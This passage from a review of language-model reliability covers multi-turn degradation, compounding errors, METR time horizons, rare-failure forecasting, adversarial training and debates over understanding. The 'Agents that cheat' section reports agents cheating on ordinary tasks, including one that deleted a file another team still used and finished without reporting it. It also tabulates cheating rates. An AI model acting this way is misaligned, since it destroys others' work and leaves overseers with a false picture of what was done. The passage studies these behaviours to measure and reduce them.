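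Laban and Hayashi give the overall loss as 39%, averaged over six tasks. Their introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, but the individual model scores in their table show a larger one, from about 84% to 49% when averaged over all 15 models and the table's four tasks. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions about what the user wanted.

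Laban and Hayashi used the spread of the ten scores for each instruction to separate lost ability from lost consistency. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of those scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model's average falls from 100% to 60%. If it now always fails on 40% of the instructions, its aptitude falls to 60% and its unreliability stays at zero. If it instead succeeds 60% of the time on every instruction, its aptitude stays close to 100% and its unreliability rises to nearly 100 points. The measured results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points.

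The models could therefore still complete most of the tasks in some conversations. But aptitude is a generous measure because, like pass@k, it describes what a model can do with several attempts. When each run is either right or wrong, two successes in ten runs are enough for a perfect score under the usual way of computing percentiles.

In a further experiment, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in a final message after the split conversation. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 90.9% it scored when given the same list with no prior conversation. The model had all the information in one place both times, so the remaining 14-point loss must come from the earlier exchange, which included its own wrong answers. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may get better results by putting the full request in a new conversation than by continuing to correct the old one.

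Making the output less random, by setting the model to pick the most probable token nearly every time, cut unreliability by more than half when instructions were complete. When instructions were split across a conversation, unreliability stayed at around 30 points or more, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Unlike the simulated user, real users may object to a wrong answer, which would help, but they may also change their minds or never supply a missing detail. Laban and Hayashi think their figures probably underestimate the problem for that reason. The effect appeared with only two messages, so it doesn't depend on the simulated user revealing one fact at a time.

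Nobody appears to have rerun the full test on late-2026 models, but research from earlier in the year treats the gap as unsolved. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to models misreading users' intent rather than lacking ability, which fits the small loss of aptitude. The paper also reports a method that reduces the gap.

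Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) write in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still do worse when a task is spread over a conversation than when it comes in a single message. They trained small open models to close this gap, using two copies of each model. The teacher copy saw the whole task at once, the student copy saw it spread over a conversation, and training moved the student's answers towards the teacher's. Afterwards, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance in conversations. This strongly suggests that the failure comes from how developers train models and is avoidable, though the largest commercial models may respond differently to this training.

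### How step errors compound

A long task requires many steps to go right. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result, a task with $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. With 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

Solving $p^n = s$ for $n$ gives the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$:

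$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% it can complete 693, and at 99.99% about 6,900. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) uses this relationship to argue that a gain too small to notice on a short test can greatly extend the tasks a model can complete. The formula also shows that tasks must be much shorter for a model to complete them reliably. For any per-step accuracy $p$, the length a model completes 80% of the time is about a third of the length it completes half the time, and the length it completes 99% of the time is about one sixty-ninth.

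If a model catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. An external check can help far more. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude has 17 million lines. At one uncorrected error per million lines, a proof that long would have about a one in 24 million chance of being error-free. Lean made the proof possible by rejecting faulty steps so that the model could try again.

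Errors can also make later errors more likely, which breaks the assumption of independence in the other direction. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that matched words to numbers. At each turn the user named words from it, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. They planted mistakes in the record of the model's earlier answers and graded each update relative to the previous total, so that old mistakes were not counted again. The more mistakes the record contained, the more often the model got its next update wrong.

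They call this self-conditioning. Pretraining is a plausible cause, since a text with many errors usually continues with more of them, and a good predictor learns this pattern. Larger models still showed the effect, but reasoning models largely did not. Self-conditioning doesn't change $p^n$, because in that formula a single mistake already ruins the task. It matters when a model could still recover, because the mistake it needs to notice also makes its next steps less reliable. Removing failed attempts from the record may therefore help an agent, as starting a new conversation helps a chatbot user.

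### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a widely discussed Apple paper by Shojaee and colleagues, studied long solutions to puzzles with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

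Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly. On the easiest puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on harder ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. The researchers took this collapse as a sign of a fundamental limitation, partly because the reasoning models wrote less reasoning as they approached it, and partly because giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

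*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, raises several objections, including that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple team marked models wrong for failing to solve these versions. The objection is correct and invalidates the results for those versions.

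The objection about output limits is only partly right. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, and at roughly ten tokens per move the answer would exceed the 64,000-token limit. But accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks, where the list of moves takes only about 10,000 tokens. According to the comment, models could also write a short program that solves 15 disks. That shows they had learned the algorithm, but because it appears in many textbooks, writing it down is mostly a test of recall.

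Compounding errors explain much of what remains. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve seven disks 28% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply to zero without a separate limit on reasoning. The comment adds that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, and Apple's own results support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The river-crossing puzzle is solvable, so this is a real failure. It may have happened because the Tower of Hanoi appears much more often in training text.

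The paper therefore remains good evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions, even when given the procedure, but not that this limit is permanent. Later that year, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could carry out more than a thousand steps of their addition task in a single reply.

### Success on long tasks at different levels of reliability

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, work under less artificial conditions, where they can run code and repair mistakes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. Length means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. METR fits a curve to each agent's results on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which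 the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% success rate.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) posted on the forum LessWrong. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was only about one hour.

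If failures came from independent errors at a constant rate, an agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks that take people 12 hours would succeed on 80% of tasks that take them nearly four hours. The actual gap between those two task lengths is much wider because some tasks are far harder for an agent than others of the same length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

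METR doesn't report a time horizon for 99% success. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to 99% would give about half a minute, but a few broken tasks could change that estimate greatly, and measuring it properly would require many more very short tasks.

The longest horizons are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The task set that METR (2026) released in January has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them. Fithian (2026) also found, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

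METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how cheating was counted. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 11.3 hours if cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that current models' abilities are also getting harder to measure.

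The figures are lower for everyday work. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The comparison is rough, because it converts scores on a general capability index into time horizons and compares them with results on different kinds of work. But METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none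 met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Agents that cheat

Cheating affects more than measurement, because an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut may hand over work that looks finished. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The table shows the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, for seven of the 20 models.

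| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Only the large differences between models are informative. Cheating 7.5 percentage points more often in just one scenario would raise a model's overall rate by 0.3 points, which is the whole difference between the two GPT-6.2 models. Cheating rates vary widely among models of similar age, which suggests that training strongly influences cheating. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of runs, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks like these.

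Gray Swan's definition covers more than tampering with a test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A check that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

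## Rare failures and failures found by deliberate search

A few hundred runs are enough to reveal an agent that cheats in 0.8% of them, but a fault that occurs once in a million runs will almost certainly not appear. Developers usually test a model on thousands of inputs, and users may then send it billions. Someone who searches for inputs that make the model fail can also trigger a very rare fault often.

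### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

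The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. To bring it down to one in a million, a tester needs three million trials without a failure.

The rule applies only if the trials are independent draws from the inputs that people will send. Asking 30 questions 100 times each gives 3,000 trials but only 30 questions, so the model could still fail every time on about 10% of all questions (3/30). Developers who fix each failure and rerun the same test until the model passes can't use the rule, because they have selected a model that passes that test.

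A model that fails once in a million queries and receives 100 million queries a day will fail about 100 times a day. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing the fault, and a test of a million queries still has a 37% chance. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, the same fault would appear about 2,500 times a day.

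A failure rate of one in a million can mean that each query has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, or that the model always fails on one query in a million. In the second case, anyone who finds that query can repeat the failure at will.

### Forecasting the worst queries

Most models fall between these extremes, with failure probabilities that vary from query to query. A query that produced a good answer in testing may still have a 0.1% or a 10% chance of producing a bad one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for each test query. They then use the way the highest values grow with the number of queries to predict failures that have not yet appeared.

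Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the model and the queries. Every tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The value of $-\ln Q(n)$ has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third, one query in 10,000 will fail more than 4.6% of the time, one in 100,000 more than 13%, and one in a million more than 25%.

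The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues plot the ten highest test results on a scale where the formula becomes a straight line, then extend the line.

The main experiments used attempts to get forbidden information from Claude models released in 2024. With 900 test queries, the forecast of the highest failure probability among 90,000 queries was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test results, did worse, underestimating the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line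 method.

A second experiment varied the instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job, such as sales, and counted a failure when the model chose a power-seeking or similar action in a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points. The error rose to 14 points when none of the test instructions had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

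Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method makes two strong assumptions. The line has to stay straight far beyond the test data, and the test has to include the kinds of query that fail worst. If a model mishandles dates from before the Gregorian calendar and no test question involves such dates, the test results will provide little information about how badly the model fails on them.

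Schwarzer and Niekum tested Jones and colleagues' forecast on real user prompts labelled as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though it extrapolated to a set only about eight times as large as the test set. They chose that example to illustrate a large error. Still, forecasting from thousands of test queries to billions of real ones requires far more extrapolation than Jones and colleagues' own experiments, which extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000.

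Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error to about a third and barely changed the model. But their new test prompts were of the same kinds as the training prompts, so the results don't show that a forecast would cover a kind of failure nobody had thought of.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

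Forecasting requires a failure probability for each test query, which is expensive to measure if failures appear only once in 10,000 answers. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing from a different distribution $q$, in which failures are common, and correcting for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of $x$, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[x \text{ is a failure}]\right]$$

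Suppose the original model gives a certain wrong answer 0.01% of the time and an altered version gives it 20% of the time. Each time the altered model gives that answer, it counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a failure. In 1,000 samples from the altered model, the answer appears about 200 times, which adds up to 0.1 failures. Dividing 0.1 by 1,000 gives the original model's rate of 0.01%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) create the altered model by adjusting the original model's internal activity. In tests that included hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the probability of a bad answer by several orders of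 magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording can be badly wrong for another user's wording.

The estimate will be unreliable unless the altered model produces the same kinds of failure as the original. Liu and colleagues avoid building an altered model. Their method generates many partial answers with the original model, pausing at intervals to copy those that seem to be heading for a failure and drop some of the others. It weights each remaining answer to correct for the copying and dropping. They prove that the estimate is right on average however the method groups the partial answers, though a poor grouping makes it noisier.

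These methods estimate the chance of a bad answer to a given query. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead studied how often random inputs, such as strings of Python code, lead a model to output a particular token. They used small models with one, two or four layers that always output their most probable token, so only the input was random. The tokens they chose appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, but limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

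Two methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare token use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, doesn't need to find any. It records the model's final internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 records, this would give 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, so the estimate can be wrong if they are correlated. Pairing every height in a survey with every weight would cause a similar error, because tall people tend to weigh more.

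Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

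Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million event can consist of six one-in-ten steps. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered from token to token. It did best or about equally well when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized more, the older method's tendency to overestimate became an advantage, so a safety auditor might reasonably prefer it.

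Wu and Hilton have a good argument for keeping up work on methods that don't search. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a seemingly random string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but its probability is easy to estimate at one in $2^{256}$. A failure that someone planted through corrupted training data could be similarly hard to find. But both studies so far cover only single tokens from tiny models, whereas a serious failure in an assistant may involve a long answer or a series of actions.

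### Adversarial inputs in pictures and text

Finding an adversarial input is an optimisation problem. The searcher takes an input with correct answer $y$ and looks among its permitted variants $x'$ for the one that maximises the model's error $\ell(f(x'),y)$. The idea became prominent with image classifiers. Kumar and Mishra credit Szegedy and colleagues (2014) with finding that changes too small for people to notice can fool a neural network.

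A simple linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies each of a picture's 150,000 numbers by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score adds 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15 to it. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by only about 0.04. A classifier can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still fail when someone chooses the noise. Neural networks aren't linear, but an attacker can calculate how the error responds to a small change in each number (the gradient), move every number slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeat.

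A search over text can't move gradually, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a token, so the searcher has to test the promising replacements. Wu and Hilton's small models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so a search for a 20-token text has more than $10^{93}$ possibilities.

Changing one token can also change the right answer. Removing "not" from "the food was not good" should change a review classifier's verdict, and changing 48 + 37 to 48 + 39 should change a model's answer. Arithmetic is convenient for automatic searches because a program can recompute the sum, but someone usually has to read an altered review and decide what it means.

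Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search for failures may find some so rare that no user would ever encounter them, or miss common ones because it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. People have also found inputs that bypass models' safety training.

### Adversarial training and the Redwood project

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a model fails, add them with correct answers to the training data, and retrain the model. They then search again, because the old examples are a poor guide to where the new model fails. Finally, they test the model with a kind of search that they didn't use in training. If a model often makes mistakes when adding numbers with many carries, training on such sums might teach it to carry properly, or only to handle the patterns that the search found. Wu and Hilton note that protection against one search method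 generally transfers poorly to others.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make this approach highly reliable. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system that continued short stories, with a classifier meant to block any continuation in which a character was injured. They chose injuries because people can recognise them fairly easily, though some cases were subtle. The first classifier missed one in which a character is told to look at their hand because "It's your only one!"

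The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and added the successful attacks to its training data each time. Contractors first wrote stories that fooled it, and GPT-3 then paraphrased many of these. In the third round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. After all three rounds, contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13 minutes for the original classifier. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44.

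On ordinary stories, the training made no measurable difference. Of 100,033 test examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Even this large test could hardly have detected an improvement, since two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.26%. The low miss rate came mainly from a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations.

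Four months after the paper, Redwood Research wrote in a retrospective that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that the first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a team member had found an unmistakable injury that the final classifier let through. Redwood suggested that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks. The contractors had also submitted mostly borderline cases, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. The project is therefore weak evidence against adversarial training in general, but it shows how a model can get better at resisting familiar attacks without becoming more reliable in ordinary use.

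### Larger models and longer reasoning

The Redwood classifier had only 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to make far fewer mistakes but thought the basic problem would remain. Schwarzer and Niekum's 2026 results fit that expectation in one respect, since forecasts of the worst failures were too low for models of every size they tested, with no trend as size increased. This finding is about how predictable failures are, so larger models could still have fewer of them.

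Longer reasoning can help against deliberate attacks. Jones and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) in which models became more robust when they used more computation to answer. In arithmetic, this might work because a model that writes out a sum may correct an error caused by an irrelevant remark in the prompt. But an attacker can also search for inputs that mislead the longer reasoning. Reasoning models scored high on the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues collected, but that test didn't include a search for new questions that would defeat those models, so it doesn't show that they resist deliberate attacks. Angell and colleagues left reasoning models out of their estimates of rare failures because of the compute required.

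### What a worst-case guarantee would require

For a narrow enough task, a tester can check every case. For example, there are a million ways to add two numbers from 0 to 999. If the wording never changes and the model always outputs its most probable token, running all million sums once shows which ones it gets wrong. If the user may put any 20 tokens in front of the sum, each sum has more than $10^{93}$ possible prompts, and only a mathematical proof about the model could cover them all.

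Such proofs exist for some image classifiers and show that no change below a certain size can alter the label of a given picture. They require an exact definition of the permitted changes, and the original label must remain correct under all of them. For open-ended text, nobody has an exact definition of the permitted changes or of a correct output. "Any reasonable rewording" and "a fair summary of this letter" are too vague to use in a proof. Even with both definitions, the proof would have to cover a network with billions of parameters and every conversation that could lead up to the request.

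With random sampling, every wrong answer remains possible unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, because the calculation that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Without that exclusion, a guarantee could only set an upper limit on the probability of failure.

In mathematics, people check the model's output in Lean, a proof assistant, instead of testing the model for rare failures. A calculator can check a sum in the same way, but there is no equivalent for legal advice or a summary of a letter.

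## Fluent output and the question of understanding

Lean checks a proof the same way whether or not its author understood it. For most other writing, people deciding whether to rely on a model often ask whether it understands what it writes. That question combines at least three others, about consistency, internal models and meaning.

### Three questions about one model

A passenger using a model that gives directions on the London Underground might ask whether it applies what it knows consistently, so that its directions are still right for an unusual journey or an oddly worded request. A researcher might ask whether it has an internal model of the network, meaning internal activity that represents the stations and connections and that its answers depend on. A philosopher might ask whether the word "Paddington" means anything to the model, or whether only the passenger connects it with a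 place.

Having a consistent model of a subject is different from understanding the words used to describe it. A route-planning program is consistent and contains a map, but hardly anyone thinks that station names mean anything to it. A tourist who knows that "Paddington" names a station may still give bad directions.

A tester can measure consistency with many new cases, as Kelly and colleagues did with their families of related questions. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework that tests explanations as well as answers. Right answers are only indirect evidence of an internal model. A better test is to find the supposed map in the language model's activity, alter it, and see whether the directions it gives change to match. Meaning is the hardest to test because, as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out, a speaker whose words are connected to the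 world and one whose words are not can produce identical text. The evidence for meaning therefore depends on a theory of what gives words their meaning.

### The octopus and the stochastic parrot

The best-known argument that text alone can't supply meaning comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict how each of them replies, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It manages small talk, and it can reply with praise when the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say the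 octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. The paper argues that a system that learns only from text can't learn meaning, because the text contains the expressions but nothing that shows what they are about.

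Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, applied this to real models. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training text according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". They also wrote that its text is not grounded in any model of the world. The phrase combines a claim about meaning with a claim about internal models, and experiments can test only the second.

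Those who doubt that language models understand text cite models that did well on tests of understanding by using accidental clues. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe one case. A test question gave an argument for letting felons vote that mentioned someone who had stolen a car at 17. It then asked whether the argument fitted better with the statement that car theft is a felony or the statement that it is not. BERT, a model from 2018, came close to human scores on such questions. But words such as "not" helped predict the right answer, and when researchers altered the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

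Mitchell and Krakauer describe both sides of the debate over whether large language models understand language. One side pointed to the models' fluency and their scores on tests of language and reasoning, and expected larger models to do even better. The other replied that people readily attribute understanding to anything that talks, and that nobody has good intuitions about what statistical correlations can produce at such a scale. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

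Mitchell and Krakauer tie human understanding to concepts, meaning compact mental models of causes that let people generalise from little data and imagine what would happen if things were different. They thought the language models of 2022 largely lacked such concepts. But they left open whether it is a category error to say that a language model understands, whether language models might develop such concepts, and whether enormous numbers of correlations could serve the same purpose without them.

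### Replies to the octopus argument

The bear thought experiment was also a prediction about language models, and the prediction has failed. GPT-2, a model from 2019, wrote nonsense when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea for help, but any current assistant gives sensible advice. The octopus had overheard only two people's conversations, while a language model learns from a vast number of descriptions by people who have seen bears and handled sticks. Such descriptions can evidently replace experience when the task is to give advice.

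Bender and Koller could answer that good advice doesn't show that the words mean anything to the adviser. That position is coherent, but to take it they would have to give up their claims about what such a system would get wrong.

The premise that models learn only from text has also become less accurate. Current assistants also learn from pictures, and post-training rewards answers that pass a program's checks. A model that learns from the results of running its own code gets information about what the code does that isn't stated in the code's text. This is still less than sharing an intention with another speaker.

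Other replies dispute the definition of meaning. In one theory, a word gets its meaning from its role among other words and concepts. Mitchell and Krakauer quote Piantadosi and Hill (2022), who apply this theory to language models. The theory works well for "prime number" or "bankruptcy", which people learn mainly through their connections to other ideas, and less well for "tickle", Mitchell and Krakauer's example of a word that people understand through a sensation.

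Another theory, associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that what a word refers to depends on its history. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when using the word "elm", because other speakers connect it to the trees. Mandelkern and Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that a model's words might refer in the same way, through the history of the text it learned from. But a parrot also repeats words with a history, so reference probably also requires an intention to use the word as others do. Whether a model has intentions is as disputed as whether it understands.

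*Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects the demand for grounded meaning, arguing that a language is the totality of its texts. It concludes that models are imperfect because they model only language. This defends their linguistic competence but concedes much of what Bender and Koller claimed about the world outside the text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that current models have substantial "functional understanding" in bounded domains, such as multi-step reasoning, but lack the kind that depends on a body and continuous learning.

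### How a model can pass a test made for people

Consistency is easier to study than meaning, but a tester has to decide how many questions are enough. Exams for people contain few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a formal condition.

Let $\mathcal X$ be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function $f:\mathcal X\to\{0,1\}$ that gives 1 to the texts it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. Call the correct interpretation $f^*$ and the set of interpretations that people actually hold $\mathcal F_h$. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ that is enough to prove understanding in a person:

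$$f\in\mathcal F_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

Suppose people have only three ideas of what a haiku is: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, which is right, three lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any poem of three lines. A single poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is then enough to test whether a person understands haikus, because only someone with the right idea rejects it. Such a test is called a keystone. But there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways to sort ten poems into haikus and others, and if the test poem is one of the ten, half of these ways leave it out of the haikus. A model that accepts only poems about nature might reject the test poem because it is about a bus, and so pass the test with an idea of haikus that no person has.

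Mancoridis and colleagues call it potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, when a model's interpretation agrees with $f^*$ on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere. They show that keystones are a valid test for models if $\mathcal F_l$, the set of interpretations that models can have, equals $\mathcal F_h$. It would be enough for $\mathcal F_l$ to be a subset of $\mathcal F_h$, but nobody has a reason to expect even that. The reversal curse is an earlier example. A person who can name the film that someone directed can normally also name the film's director, but a model may be unable to.

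Psychological tests have the same problem. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks, which test whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. GPT-4 also did better than people on irony. The review cites other results as reason to doubt that a test of this ability in people is also valid for models.

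### A rhyme that GPT-4o could define but not write

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line in a four-line ABAB poem whose other lines end in "out", "frost" and "lost". The word had to rhyme with "out", as "about" does, but GPT-4o wrote "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

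In this example, the definition is the keystone and the completed poem is the potemkin. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no person would give this combination of answers. That seems right for someone who has time to reread the poem. The mistake is not random, though, because "soft" shares a vowel with "frost" and "lost", the line endings on either side of it. A model that answers at once may have continued the nearest pattern of sounds.

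The example is also a problem for the formal definition, which assumes that a model judges each text the same way every time. GPT-4o treated "out" and "soft" as a rhyme when it wrote the poem but not when asked whether they rhymed, so it had no single $f$ to compare with $f^*$.

### How often models misapplied what they had defined

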